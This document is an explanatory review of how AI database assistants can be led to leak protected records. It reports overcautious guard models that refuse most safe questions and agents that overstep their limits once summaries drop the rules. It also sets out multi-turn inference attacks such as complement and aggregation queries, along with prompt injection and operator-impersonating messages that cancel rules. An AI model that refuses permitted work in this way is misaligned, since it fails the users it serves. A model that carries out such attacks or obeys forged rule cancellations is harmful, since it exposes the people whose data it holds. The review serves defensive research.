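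Repeating the rule before every answer could help a model that no longer applies it, but would not restore a missing class list. To find out which problem an assistant has, a tester can run the same long conversation twice, ending once with a direct request for the names of the students with a disability and once with the second half of a complement query. An assistant that refuses the direct request but answers the other question is still following the rule but has failed to link the two halves of the query.

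## How often models and products fail

A safety check can fail in two ways. At the school, it may answer the second half of a complement query, or it may refuse a teacher who only wants a class average. A single overall score hides which of these happened, so researchers also report two separate rates:

```
recall      = leaking conversations flagged / all leaking conversations
specificity = safe conversations answered  / all safe conversations
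```

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. A check that refuses everything has a recall of 100% and a specificity of 0%, and a check that answers everything has the reverse. If half the test conversations are safe, both have an accuracy of 50%.

### Models that refuse too much or too little

Song and colleagues measured these rates on *SecureSQL* in 2024, for 15 models from six families. Their percentages imply 464 leaking conversations and 468 safe ones. They tested each model with zero, one, three and five worked examples. For comparison, five undergraduates judged 100 conversations each.

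| | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 94% | 96% | at least 92% |
| Qwen1.5-32B, five examples | 61.7% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 60.2% | 83.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, no examples | 60.0% | 44.4% | 75.4% |
| CodeLlama-34B, no examples | 49.0% | 97.4% | 1.1% |

Alibaba's smaller Qwen model had the highest accuracy among all 60 combinations of model and number of examples, but it still missed almost half of the leaks. GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model, Qwen1.5-72B, had nearly the same accuracy as each other, but GPT-4o refused almost two thirds of the safe conversations, while Qwen1.5-72B missed more than half of the leaks. CodeLlama-34B, a Meta model for programming, flagged nearly every conversation.

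Worked examples often changed how readily a model refused without making it better at telling leaks from safe questions. With five examples, GPT-3.5-turbo's recall rose from 50.2% to 74.4%, but its specificity fell from 54.7% to 12.6%. GPT-4o's recall fell and its specificity rose, while its accuracy barely changed.

Some of the false refusals are debatable. GPT-4o answered only 19% of the "suspicious" items, which include the request for patients' addresses.

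Attacks that needed common sense or arithmetic were harder to detect than direct requests. This was true of 14 of the 15 models when they were given no examples. GPT-4o flagged 88.2% of direct requests and 68.1% of these inference attacks, and GPT-3.5-turbo flagged 60.5% and 31.0%. On attacks that relied on the user's outside knowledge, nine models did worse than on direct requests and six did better. These attacks may not be consistently harder to detect because a question such as "Which department heads were born outside California?" still mentions the protected fact.

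Song and colleagues also made the models' task easier by assuming that a developer would first pick out the relevant earlier questions, so the models did not have to find them in a long conversation.

A persistent user would have succeeded more often than these rates suggest. In a separate experiment on six of the models, Song and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt injection on each leaking conversation. GPT-4o's recall dropped to between 21.9% and 39.8%, depending on the injection. Recall was zero for all six models when a conversation counted as a failure if any of the four injections worked.

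### Which attacks models recognise

In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested 13 models on ShieldSQL, giving each model one worked example. Before any special training, the models' accuracy ranged from 51% to 79%. The published percentages imply that 292 conversations were unsafe and 248 were safe, so a program that refused everything would have scored 54%, higher than three of the smaller models.

The table shows how often GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the model with the highest accuracy, gave the right verdict. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4o use the inferred counts.

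| Type | Items | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive targeting | 25 | 96.0% (80–99) | 84.0% |
| Extreme-value ordering | 30 | 93.3% (79–98) | 96.7% |
| Complement query | 25 | 92.0% (75–98) | 84.0% |
| Direct attack | 30 | 86.7% (70–95) | 86.7% |
| Boundary probing | 41 | 63.4% (48–76) | 80.5% |
| Brute-force enumeration | 42 | 61.9% (47–75) | 59.5% |
| Aggregation inference | 30 | 50.0% (33–67) | 43.3% |
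| Safe | 248 | 90.7% (86–94) | 91.9% |

The detection rates in the first four rows are too close to rank. GPT-4o detected 23 of 25 complement queries and 26 of 30 direct attacks, a difference that could easily be chance. But the results refine the earlier finding that inference attacks are harder to detect. Some kinds of inference attack were no harder for GPT-4o to detect than direct attacks, but it missed half of those that used sums and averages.

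Two of these scores should be interpreted cautiously because a single question often reveals an extreme-value attack, and a model loses marks on enumeration if it judges an unsuccessful guess harmless.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the choice of safe questions affects the overall score. Liu and colleagues give its results on both tests, from which recall and specificity follow:

| DeepSeek-V3 | *SecureSQL* | ShieldSQL |
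|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 79.4% |
| Recall | 71% | 69% |
| Specificity | 52% | 92% |

The model caught about the same share of leaks in SecureSQL and ShieldSQL. It scored 18 points higher on ShieldSQL because it wrongly refused far fewer safe conversations. Many of SecureSQL's safe items closely resemble attacks, while ShieldSQL's include ordinary questions with an irrelevant security constraint. The higher score therefore doesn't show that models had become better at detecting leaks.

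False refusals would matter more in everyday use than in either test, because few users are attackers. If an organisation had 1,000 conversations in a week and ten were attacks, a check with GPT-4o's ShieldSQL rates would stop about seven of the attacks and refuse about 92 honest conversations. With GPT-4o's *SecureSQL* rates, it would stop about eight and refuse more than 600. Most real questions are probably easier to judge than *SecureSQL*'s look-alikes, so 600 is likely to be much too high.

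### Why lists are easier than totals

A complement query is recognisable because its condition is the exact opposite of the one in the rule. At the school, the rule protects students with a disability on record, and the second question asks for students without one. A model that detects this needs no calculation or student count, because the names missing from the answer are the protected ones in any table.

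Leaks through totals are harder to detect. To detect the one in Liu and colleagues' example with id numbers, a model has to plan a multiplication and a subtraction without having any of the numbers, because the history contains only questions and SQL.

Harmless questions look much like those used in an attack, and whether an average identifies anyone depends on the rows being averaged. Even a careful model may therefore have to guess whether a question is harmless.

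These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test them. Their results give little support to the simpler explanation that complement queries mention protected columns more often. A rule that only searched the correct SQL for protected columns flagged 88% of complement queries and 80% of aggregation attacks, yet GPT-4o did far worse on the aggregation attacks.

Eleven of the 13 models detected aggregation inference less often than complement queries. The two exceptions, Llama3-8B and CodeLlama-7B, scored lower overall than a model that refused everything would have. Llama3-70B was the extreme case, detecting two of the 30 aggregation attacks and answering 97% of safe conversations.

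### More turns

Liu and colleagues also plotted accuracy for conversations of one, two and three turns. They report that most methods get worse as turns are added, but the plot includes only two small models that they had not trained themselves, and neither shows a clear decline. Llama3-8B stayed near chance, and Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly but unsteadily. The versions they had trained held up better.

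The comparison also doesn't separate an attack's length from its difficulty. A direct attack takes one turn, while an attack with a filler question usually takes three, so a drop at three turns could come from the kind of attack rather than the number of turns.

The closest figures for longer conversations come from groups of AI agents. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, after one turn agents had disclosed an average of 0.02 protected values per conversation through their behaviour, and after 20 turns the average was 0.32. Most of the 311 disclosures came early, but 69 came between turns 10 and 20, and a three-turn test would have missed them.

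### Attacks on working systems

Whereas *SecureSQL* and ShieldSQL prompt a model for a verdict, Wang and colleagues attacked complete systems and recorded what happened. They tested four open-source data agents and two commercial services, Databricks' Genie Code and the conversational agent in Google's BigQuery. They reached the commercial services through the standard interfaces in May 2026, with the default access controls in place.

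The researchers wrote 25 attacks for each of 14 techniques, 350 in all. They tested BigQuery on only 275 of them because it supports only SQL, and tested the other five systems on the full set. They then repeated the full set on DB-GPT, an open-source agent, with three more language models, for a total of 3,075 tests.

Only two of the 14 techniques reconstruct protected data by combining permitted answers. The user plans the queries in one, and the agent plans them in the other. The table shows the attack success rates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated as if the 25 attacks were a random sample.

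| System | User plans the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 0% (0–13) | 4% (1–20) |
| BigQuery | 12% (4–30) | 12% (4–30) |
| DB-GPT with Sonnet 4.6 | 16% (6–35) | 8% (2–25) |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% (14–48) | 8% (2–25) |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% (17–52) | 4% (1–20) |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% (27–63) | 40% (23–59) |

Seven of 100 attempts on the commercial services succeeded. Success rates on DB-GPT were mostly higher and varied with the language model, even though the rest of the software stayed the same.

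With three of the four models, DB-GPT resisted attacks much better when it had to plan the queries itself, perhaps because a broad request makes the purpose easier to recognise. With DeepSeek-V3.2, there was almost no difference. At least one other open-source agent did worse when it planned the queries. Across the four open-source agents, user-planned attacks succeeded 8% to 44% of the time and agent-planned attacks 20% to 40%, so the agent with the 8% rate must have had a rate of at least 20% when it did the planning.

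### What counts as a success

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it has any unauthorized effect. These effects range from grade 1 on their severity scale, where the effect stays within a single response, to grade 4, where it reaches the host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace.

The published breakdown by grade combines reconstruction with four other techniques, including attacks that run malicious code, so it doesn't show how serious the successful reconstructions were. The grades also don't measure how much protected data the attacker recovered. Wang and colleagues report only success rates for the commercial services, because those services don't expose the execution records needed for grading.

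Attacks sometimes fail because the assistant works poorly, so a failed attack is not always evidence of a good defence. DataInterpreter, one of the open-source agents, often failed to connect a task to the database, so many attacks never reached the data. An assistant can also stop an attack by accident when it writes the wrong SQL.

Databricks appears to have done better than that. In many of the failed attempts to make it break a policy, it cited the policy it had to follow. But the study did not measure false refusals, so it cannot show whether Databricks would also have refused similar questions from honest users.

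A product that resists reconstruction can still be vulnerable to other attacks. When Wang and colleagues planted misleading documents among the data, Databricks gave the attacker's preferred answer in 80% of attempts.

### Zero successes in 25 attempts

No user-planned reconstruction worked on Databricks, but that doesn't put the true rate at zero. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all 25 would fail is:

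```
0.9^25 ≈ 0.07
```

That is about one in 14, which is unlikely but not remarkable. A true success rate of 5% would produce 25 failures in a row more than a quarter of the time.

The attempts were not independent either, because they came from five templates, each applied to five databases. A system that recognises one template may well block all five versions of it, so the 25 results may contain little more information than five independent ones. The intervals in the table are therefore too narrow. Wang and colleagues designed the templates to cover different methods, so the rates describe those methods and not the mixture that real attackers would use.

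The same caution applies to comparisons between systems. Three attacks succeeded against BigQuery and none against Databricks, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If the two had equal rates, a gap at least that large would appear almost a quarter of the time. For user-planned attacks on DB-GPT, the widest gap between models, 4 successes against Sonnet 4.6 and 11 against DeepSeek-V3.2, would appear about 6% of the time. For agent-planned attacks, the gap between 1 success against Gemini 3 Flash and 10 against DeepSeek-V3.2 is harder to explain by chance, since it would appear only about once in 200 times. Every model faced the same 25 attacks, so comparing results attack by attack would be more precise, but this requires the individual results, not just the totals.

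A small sample can give a misleading failure rate, as a security test outside databases shows. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), language models attacked other models over several turns and adapted to their replies. One task was to extract a secret held in the session. GPT-5.4 revealed the secret in 1 of 15 initial attempts (7%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 30%). It did so in 6 of 60 attempts (10%) in a repeat, and in 14 of 60 (23%) when Claude Opus 4.6 was the only attacker. The last rate is more than three times the first, though still within the original interval.

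### Why the numbers do not share a scale

GPT-4o's 92% on complement queries is the share of conversations it labelled correctly, without running anything. BigQuery's 12% attack success rate means that 88% of attacks failed, whether because of a refusal, a permission check, a faulty query or some other reason. That 88% is therefore not a detection rate and is not comparable to GPT-4o's 92%.

Two useless assistants make the difference plain:

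| | *SecureSQL* accuracy | ShieldSQL accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 50% | 54% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 50% | 46% | up to 100% |

An assistant that refuses every question does no better than chance on *SecureSQL* but gets a perfect score on Wang and colleagues' measure, which includes no safe questions. DeepSeek-V3's results show that even the two accuracy scores are not directly comparable.

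The systems tested also differ. *SecureSQL* and ShieldSQL give a model the security constraint in plain English and rely on its judgement alone. A commercial service adds user permissions and its own policies. The newer models in Wang and colleagues' study were tested on different attacks than GPT-4o was, so the studies cannot show whether models improved between 2024 and 2026. Comparisons within one study are more reliable if the samples are large enough.

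### Newer models and real incidents

There appears to be no public test of how well models released in the second half of 2026 resist multi-turn inference attacks on databases. There also appears to be no documented incident in which someone worked out protected data by combining a deployed assistant's answers. GPT-4o and the other models in the first two tests are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. Wang and colleagues' results are the most recent direct evidence.

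Research from the second half of 2026 covers related problems. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) compares the SQL that models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write with and without being given a user's role and permissions. This tests whether a model respects access rules, but an inference attack can succeed without breaking any. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) is closer to the problem of combined answers. Its test cases spread facts about a person over sessions three or four weeks apart, and these facts reveal the sensitive information only when an agent combines them. However, the facts come from users' messages, not a database.

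*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) found the old statistical attack in a modern agent. The agent could not read a protected column, but it narrowed down the column's contents by filtering on it and counting the matching rows. The automatic measure recorded no failure, and the study's two judges disagreed about what the agent had disclosed.

Reported leaks from AI services often have simpler causes than multi-turn attacks. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a company that had left a database open on the internet. Anyone who found it could read the files without going through an assistant.

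The lack of reported inference attacks is weak evidence that they don't happen, because an organisation would have trouble noticing one. At the school, the log would show a request for the class lists and another for a list of the students who need no special exam arrangements, both from someone with permission to ask.

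## Defences that read the conversation

An assistant can check for leaks before writing the SQL, after writing it, or after the database returns the rows. Liu and colleagues compared rule checks at all three points with guard models and with an assistant they trained to recognise leaks itself. Most of these defences read the earlier turns, but only some consider the turns together, which is necessary to detect a complement query.

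### Matching sensitive terms

A rule check starts from a list of sensitive terms. Liu and colleagues' software builds the list by matching column names and values in the database against the text of the security constraint. Their question filter flags the current question if any of its words is close enough in meaning to a listed term. Their SQL filter searches the SQL of the current turn and every earlier turn, and their result filter runs all those queries and searches what they return.

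Suppose the school's list contains only "disability". The filters would then treat a complement query like this:

| Filter | "Who is in the school?" | "Who has no disability on record?" |
|---|---|---|
| Question filter | No match | Matches the question |
| SQL filter | No match | Matches the WHERE clause |
| Result filter | Eight names, no match | Six names, no match |

The result filter misses the attack because both answers contain only names. The question filter depends on the wording and might allow "Who needs no special exam arrangements?" The SQL filter would catch that question if the assistant translated it into a condition on the disability column.

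But the SQL filter would also block staff from asking how many students have a disability. Adding "name" to the list because the rule protects names would block class lists too.

The SQL filter reads the whole conversation but checks each query separately, and it flags the conversation if any query contains a listed term. Its result for the shorter list is therefore the same whether or not the user already has the class list.

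On ShieldSQL, its results depended heavily on the source of the SQL. With the test's own correct SQL, it flagged 88% of complement queries and allowed 60% of safe conversations. With SQL written by Llama3-70B, it flagged 28% and allowed 76%. A live assistant has only the SQL its model writes, so the lower detection rate is more realistic. The result filter flagged only 36% of complement queries even with correct SQL.

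On *SecureSQL*, the rule checks were 35% to 41% accurate, which is worse than refusing everything. A word list cannot distinguish that test's attacks from the safe cases that resemble them.

Liu and colleagues give the question filter's overall accuracy on ShieldSQL as 11.1%, but its scores on the ten types of conversation imply about 58%, so one of these results must be wrong. All ten scores are identical to the result filter's scores with correct SQL, and the result filter's overall accuracy is 58.2%. The version published at AAAI, an AI conference, repeats both rows. Liu and colleagues may have copied one filter's scores into the other's row, in which case the question filter's real performance on ShieldSQL is unknown. The SQL filter's overall score of 60.2% with correct SQL also looks wrong, since its component scores imply 69.4%.

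A trained classifier can replace the word list. Chafik, Ezzini and Berrada (2025), in *Enhancing security in text-to-SQL systems*, trained one small model to recognise malicious questions and another to recognise malicious SQL, using more than 10,500 labelled pairs. They aimed these classifiers at prompt injection, where a single question or query usually contains evidence of the attack, but a complement query contains no such evidence.

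### A second model as guard

Song and colleagues proposed using a second language model as a guard. After the assistant writes the SQL, the guard receives the schema, the security constraint, and the conversation's questions and SQL. It reasons step by step about whether the queries could leak sensitive data. If they could, it blocks the latest query; otherwise, the database runs it.

Unlike the SQL filter, a guard can compare queries, so it can recognise the two halves of a complement query without access to the rows.

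The guard reads users' questions, so malicious text can reach it. Song and colleagues still expect prompt injection to be harder because users cannot write to the guard directly.

Song and colleagues tested guards based on 15 models and compared each with the same model's best result without a guard. Accuracy on *SecureSQL* rose for 13 of them. Detection of attacks that use arithmetic or common sense rose for 11, while detection of attacks that use outside knowledge fell for 13. GPT-4o showed both effects:

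| GPT-4o on *SecureSQL* | Without a guard | With a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests detected | 75.0% | 80.9% |
| Arithmetic or common-sense attacks detected | 64.7% | 87.1% |
| Outside-knowledge attacks detected | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Safe items answered | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| "Suspicious" but safe items answered | 28.6% | 55.1% |
| Overall accuracy | about 60% | about 72% |

(Song and colleagues published the changes. The last column adds them to GPT-4o's scores with five worked examples.)

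The guard fails when an attack relies on outside knowledge, because it has no record of that knowledge. Without a record of what the teaching assistant overheard about Finn and Gus, a guard can reason correctly and still classify the yes-or-no answer about scores as identifying nobody.

A guard's accuracy can rise even as it detects fewer attacks. The Llama3-70B guard's overall accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points because it had become more lenient. The share of safe conversations it answered rose by 40 points, but the share of arithmetic and common-sense attacks it detected fell by 37 points.

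### Guards that refuse almost everything

On ShieldSQL, guards had the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues tested four, again with the correct SQL supplied. The table compares each with the same model when it had to judge the conversation and write the SQL itself:

| Model | Safe items answered: alone | Safe items answered: as guard | Accuracy: alone | Accuracy: as guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 57.3% | 26.9% | 52.4% | 47.4% |
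| Llama3-70B | 97.2% | 25.7% | 64.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 9.8% | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94.4% | 13.7% | 76.5% | 45.6% |

The guards caught many attacks. Qwen2.5-7B detected 92% of aggregation attacks as a guard, compared with 20% alone. But a program that refused everything would have scored 54% overall, more than any of the four guards. Even the most permissive guard would have refused nearly three quarters of the harmless conversations.

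These results are hard to reconcile with those on *SecureSQL*, where the Llama3-70B guard answered 88% of the safe items and 82% of the suspicious ones. ShieldSQL's safe items should be easier, if anything, since many pair an ordinary question with an irrelevant constraint. Liu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A difference in the prompt or conversation layout could explain it, so the ShieldSQL scores are better evidence about this set-up than about guard models in general.

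### Training the assistant itself

Liu and colleagues' own method, SafeNLIDB, trains the assistant to reason about safety and then about SQL in the same reply, instead of using a separate guard.

The training data consists of 28,883 synthetic conversations about 2,000 synthetic databases, each with one to three turns. Llama3-70B generated the attacks. For each conversation, a language model was given the correct verdict and SQL and wrote two explanations. One explained why answering the last question is safe or unsafe, and the other explained how to construct the query. The model wrote several versions, and software kept the version closest in meaning to the others, on the theory that an outlier is more likely to be wrong.

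In the first stage, which Liu and colleagues call reasoning warm-up, the assistant learns to reproduce these explanations along with the verdict and SQL. It writes SQL even when its verdict is "unsafe", because models trained to write SQL only for safe questions did not learn it well. The surrounding program must then withhold the query, since the verdict alone does not stop it from running.

The second stage is preference training. The assistant writes eight replies to each training conversation. Software checks each verdict against the label, and runs each query to see whether it returns the same result as the reference query. For the second half of the school's complement query, three of the replies might be:

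| Reply | Verdict | Condition in the SQL | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsafe (right) | `disability IS NULL` (right) | Preferred reply |
| B | Safe (wrong) | `disability IS NULL` (right) | Rejected, after A's SQL part replaces B's |
| C | Unsafe (right) | `disability = NULL` (wrong) | Rejected, after A's safety part replaces C's |

Reply C's query would return nobody because it uses an equals sign with NULL. After the replacements, B differs from A only in its safety reasoning, and C differs from A only in its SQL. Liu and colleagues use equal numbers of these two kinds of pair so that the assistant practises both skills, and they call the method alternating preference optimization. When a reply gets both parts wrong, they prefer to use it unchanged as the rejected reply. They skip conversations whose eight replies are all right or all wrong. This left about 3,600 pairs for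 Llama3-8B and 3,300 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The training objective is that of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse replies:

```
gain(reply) = log( probability under the model in training
                   / probability under the starting model )

loss = −log σ( β × [gain(preferred) − gain(rejected)] )
```

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1. Both gains start at zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in gains is log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.626. Training therefore lowers the loss by making preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones.

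The formula also shows why the replacements help. A reply's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts. If A and C have the same safety reasoning, that part contributes equally to both gains and cancels out, so only the SQL affects the loss. When A is compared with B, the shared SQL cancels only approximately, because its probability also depends on the safety reasoning before it. Without the replacements, training could partly teach the model to prefer one correct explanation over another.

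### What the training changed

Training raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 52.4% to 84.6% on ShieldSQL and from 54.9% to 64.4% on *SecureSQL*. The smaller gain is the better guide to new cases because Liu and colleagues produced ShieldSQL with the same method as the training data. The AAAI version of their paper labels ShieldSQL "in-domain" and *SecureSQL* "out-of-domain".

The two tests also improved in different ways. On ShieldSQL, the model detected more leaks (from 48% to 85%) and answered more safe questions (from 57% to 84%). On *SecureSQL*, the published scores by type imply this:

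| | Leaks detected | Safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, before training | 71% | 39% |
| Llama3-8B, after training | 54% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 11% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 63% | 63% |

Training made Llama miss more of the leaks in *SecureSQL*, but its accuracy rose because it made fewer false refusals. Its detection of direct requests, which simply ask for protected data, fell from 74.1% to 45.0%, while its detection of arithmetic and common-sense attacks rose from 56.9% to 69.5%. Qwen, by contrast, answered nearly everything before training and became more cautious afterwards. Liu and colleagues describe this as correcting each model's bias, which is fair, but an organisation that cared mainly about leaks would not welcome the change in Llama.

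SafeNLIDB scored lower on *SecureSQL* than the GPT-4o guard, which had reached about 72% in the earlier study. Liu and colleagues left that guard out of their comparison. They included guards based on Llama and Qwen models, the best of which scored 64.3%, almost the same as the trained Llama3-8B. The GPT-4o guard was given correct SQL and used a much larger model, whereas SafeNLIDB trains a small model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

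Liu and colleagues removed parts of the training to see which mattered. For Llama3-8B, the accuracies were:

| Training | *SecureSQL* | ShieldSQL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| Verdicts and SQL, without explanations | 54.0% | 67.6% |
| The same, then alternating preference training | 56.8% | 68.1% |
| Verdicts and SQL, with explanations | 57.8% | 75.6% |
| The same, then ordinary DPO | 59.9% | 77.8% |
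| The same, then alternating preference training | 64.4% | 84.6% |

Training without written explanations helped little on *SecureSQL*, adding at most 1.9 percentage points for Llama3-8B and 3.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Training Qwen on only verdicts and SQL lowered its accuracy on ShieldSQL from 69.1% to 58.9%. Preference training helped much more after the model had learned from explanations.

The evidence for alternating between safety and SQL is weaker. On *SecureSQL*, preference training with only safety errors gave 64.8%, with only SQL errors 64.0%, and with both 64.4%. These differences amount to a few items out of 932. Oddly, training on SQL errors improved the safety verdicts about as much as training on safety errors did. Training on both did give a slightly better reliability score, which takes SQL quality into account.

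It is also unclear whether one model has to both judge safety and write SQL. A separate safety model, trained on the same safety explanations and paired with an untrained SQL model, scored 59.8% on SecureSQL and 72.4% on ShieldSQL. The closest comparison is the joint model after the warm-up stage, which scored 57.8% and 75.6%. The full method's larger lead seems to come mostly from preference training. However, adding safety explanations to training on SQL explanations raised the share of queries with the right result by 2.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

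### A reliability score with the wrong sign

An assistant that gives safe users the wrong data can still score well on accuracy, because accuracy covers only the verdict. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculate a reliability score, the average of these values over all the test items:

| Outcome | Printed value |
|---|---|
| Answers a safe question with the right result | −1 |
| Answers a safe question with a wrong result | −0.5 |
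| Refuses a safe question | −1 |
| Misses a leak | −1 |

The formula gives no value for a correctly refused attack, which presumably counts as 0. As printed, it penalises a right answer more than a wrong one. Elsewhere Liu and colleagues describe the first two values as reward and penalty settings, which suggests that a right answer should earn +1. The AAAI version omits the formula, but the published scores confirm this. Under the printed values, a system would score highest by getting every verdict right and every result wrong. Liu and colleagues treat differential privacy, which adds noise to results, as doing exactly that, and give it −15.8% on ShieldSQL. If right answers lost a point, no system could score higher than that, but the trained Llama3-8B scored −13.8%.

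With the sign corrected, all the tested systems still score below zero. On ShieldSQL, GPT-4o-mini without special training scored −14.2%, almost the same as the trained Llama. On *SecureSQL*, the trained Llama scored −24.4%, well ahead of GPT-4o-mini at −36.5%. The trained Llama's SQL was still weak, returning the right result for 51% of safe questions on *SecureSQL* and 34% on ShieldSQL.

The score weights a missed leak and a false refusal equally. A school might reasonably prefer ten unnecessary refusals to one exposed student, and would then rank the systems differently.

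### Guards for longer conversations

Research on guards in 2026 has mostly concerned harmful instructions and general chat, but some of it deals with the same problem of risk that builds up over several turns. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, calculate a running risk score from three signals:

- how far the conversation has moved from its original topic
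- how much sensitive information it has disclosed so far
- whether the model is refusing less often than before

The test used eight-turn conversations, each paired with a harmless one of the same length on a similar topic. Matching length matters because in an older test set every unsafe conversation had three turns and every safe one had one, so a program that only counted turns got a perfect score.

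Mishra and colleagues measure the chance that a guard gives a randomly chosen unsafe conversation a higher risk score than a safe one. On their synthetic test set, three existing models that read the full transcript were nearly perfect. On conversations with human-written attacks, Llama Guard 3 fell to 69.5%, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 99.7%. The scorer they trained reached 91.9%. As with SafeNLIDB, good results on synthetic conversations did not reliably carry over to other data.

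None of the three signals detects a complement query well. The topic stays the same, and a filler question about test scores would shift it more than the attack does. The assistant has refused nothing, so its refusals do not change. All six names in the shorter list were already in the class list, so a count of disclosed names would not rise when the leak happens. Mishra and colleagues found a related fault in their disclosure signal. In their test of attacks that collect facts about a person, the harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the software sometimes found more names in those than in the attacks.

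*THRD* (2026) describes a guard that judges the user's intent over the whole conversation and evaluates each reply after the assistant has sent it. The evaluation affects only the next turn, on the grounds that one reply rarely completes an attack. In a complement query, the second reply does complete the attack, so the evaluation would come too late.

*CompanionSafe* (2026) trains a guard for companion chatbots to find the turn at which a conversation becomes unsafe. Each unsafe conversation supplies two training examples, one that stops just before the first offending reply and one that includes it. In the school case, the conversation would be a safe example if it stopped at the class list and an unsafe one if it continued to the shorter list. But the two examples end differently, so a guard could tell them apart by the last reply alone, as with some of ShieldSQL's altered attacks.

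Reading the full history also costs money. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) rewrites a conversation as a single message, for instance a numbered list, before training the guard on it. Training cost then grows in proportion to the number of turns instead of its square. For 779 conversations averaging 10.6 turns, this cut the training text from 15.7 million tokens to 169,000. A numbered list of questions would suit complement queries, as long as the rewriting kept the exact conditions in each question.

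*DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday safety, provides the most recent evidence on whether current models use the conversation history. In 60 cases, the researchers changed one earlier user message and left the final request the same. In one case, a user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high.

| Model | Went ahead when the risk was present | Went ahead when it was not |
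|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

A model that ignored the history would have about the same rate in both columns. All four models clearly used the history, though they also held back in 15% to 29% of the harmless versions, sometimes by asking for clarification. These results are encouraging for history-aware checks, but the garage case is easier than an inference attack because the user states the relevant facts outright and a vehicle's height obviously matters to a garage.

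### Keeping the rule in view

A guard also needs the security constraints, which a program may lose when it summarises a long conversation. Chen tested a remedy called constraint pinning, in which the program stores the constraints separately, inserts them word for word after every summary, and checks that they are still there. Summarising had raised violations from 0% to 30%. Pinning brought them back to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens.

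Pinning the rule also reduced wrongful refusals. In a separate test, the models refused 1% of permitted actions when the rule was pinned, compared with 10% when it was left in the full history. The explicit reminder seems to have helped them tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

The remedy failed in 17% of trials when a later message impersonated the operator and claimed to cancel the rule. Labelling the pinned rule as the operator's reduced the violation rate to 10%. Chen concludes that the operator needs a way to change rules outside the conversation text, where a user cannot imitate it.

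Other studies support the explanation that missing rules cause the violations. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never overstepped their limits when the summary kept the rules, but did so in 87% of trials when it left them out. How often summaries omit rules depends on the model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* counted how many of three anti-cheating rules each summary dropped. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51.

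Pinning after a summary does not help if the rule is still in the input but the model has stopped following it. Gamage proposes repeating prohibitions every few turns, depending on how quickly the model lapses, and suggests a limit of seven turns for Qwen 3.5. Gamage states in the abstract that repetition restores compliance, but none of the study's three experimental conditions included it. *TRACE* (2026) uses a more extreme version as a comparison method, placing a general reminder to behave responsibly before and after every user message. At the school, such a reminder would have to include the actual rule and tell the model to compare the current question with earlier answers.

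Preserving the rule does not preserve the earlier request for the class list. The program could also pin the SQL from earlier turns, since SQL is usually much shorter than its results, but none of these studies tried this.

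## Defences in the database

Even a good guard model sometimes misjudges a conversation, so this section covers controls that don't depend on a model's judgement. The database can block reads of a column, compare each new total with the totals it has already released, limit how much data a task receives, or add noise to its answers.

### Taking away the column

An administrator can let staff read every column of the student table except disability. In PostgreSQL, this takes two commands:

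```sql
REVOKE SELECT ON students FROM staff;
GRANT SELECT (id, name, class, gender, score) ON students TO staff;
```

PostgreSQL then checks the user's permission for every column a query uses, including columns that appear only in WHERE or ORDER BY. The request for all names still works, but PostgreSQL rejects the request for names with no disability on record because its filter uses the forbidden column. The same check stops boundary probing, progressive targeting and the other attacks on the school's rule, because each has to read the disability column at some point.

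In PostgreSQL, permission to read a whole table covers all its columns. To hide one column from a user who has that permission, an administrator has to withdraw it with the REVOKE command, because revoking permission for the column alone has no effect while the wider permission remains.

Staff also lose the harmless statistics, such as how many students have a disability. The administrator can restore that figure with a view, a stored query that users read like a table:

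```sql
CREATE VIEW disability_counts AS
SELECT disability, COUNT(*) AS students FROM students
WHERE disability IS NOT NULL GROUP BY disability;

GRANT SELECT ON disability_counts TO staff;
```

By default, a PostgreSQL view reads its tables with its owner's permissions, so staff need permission only for the view. Staff can see from the view that one student has dyslexia and one has dyscalculia, but they cannot narrow these counts to class 1 or to boys because the view has no class or gender column.

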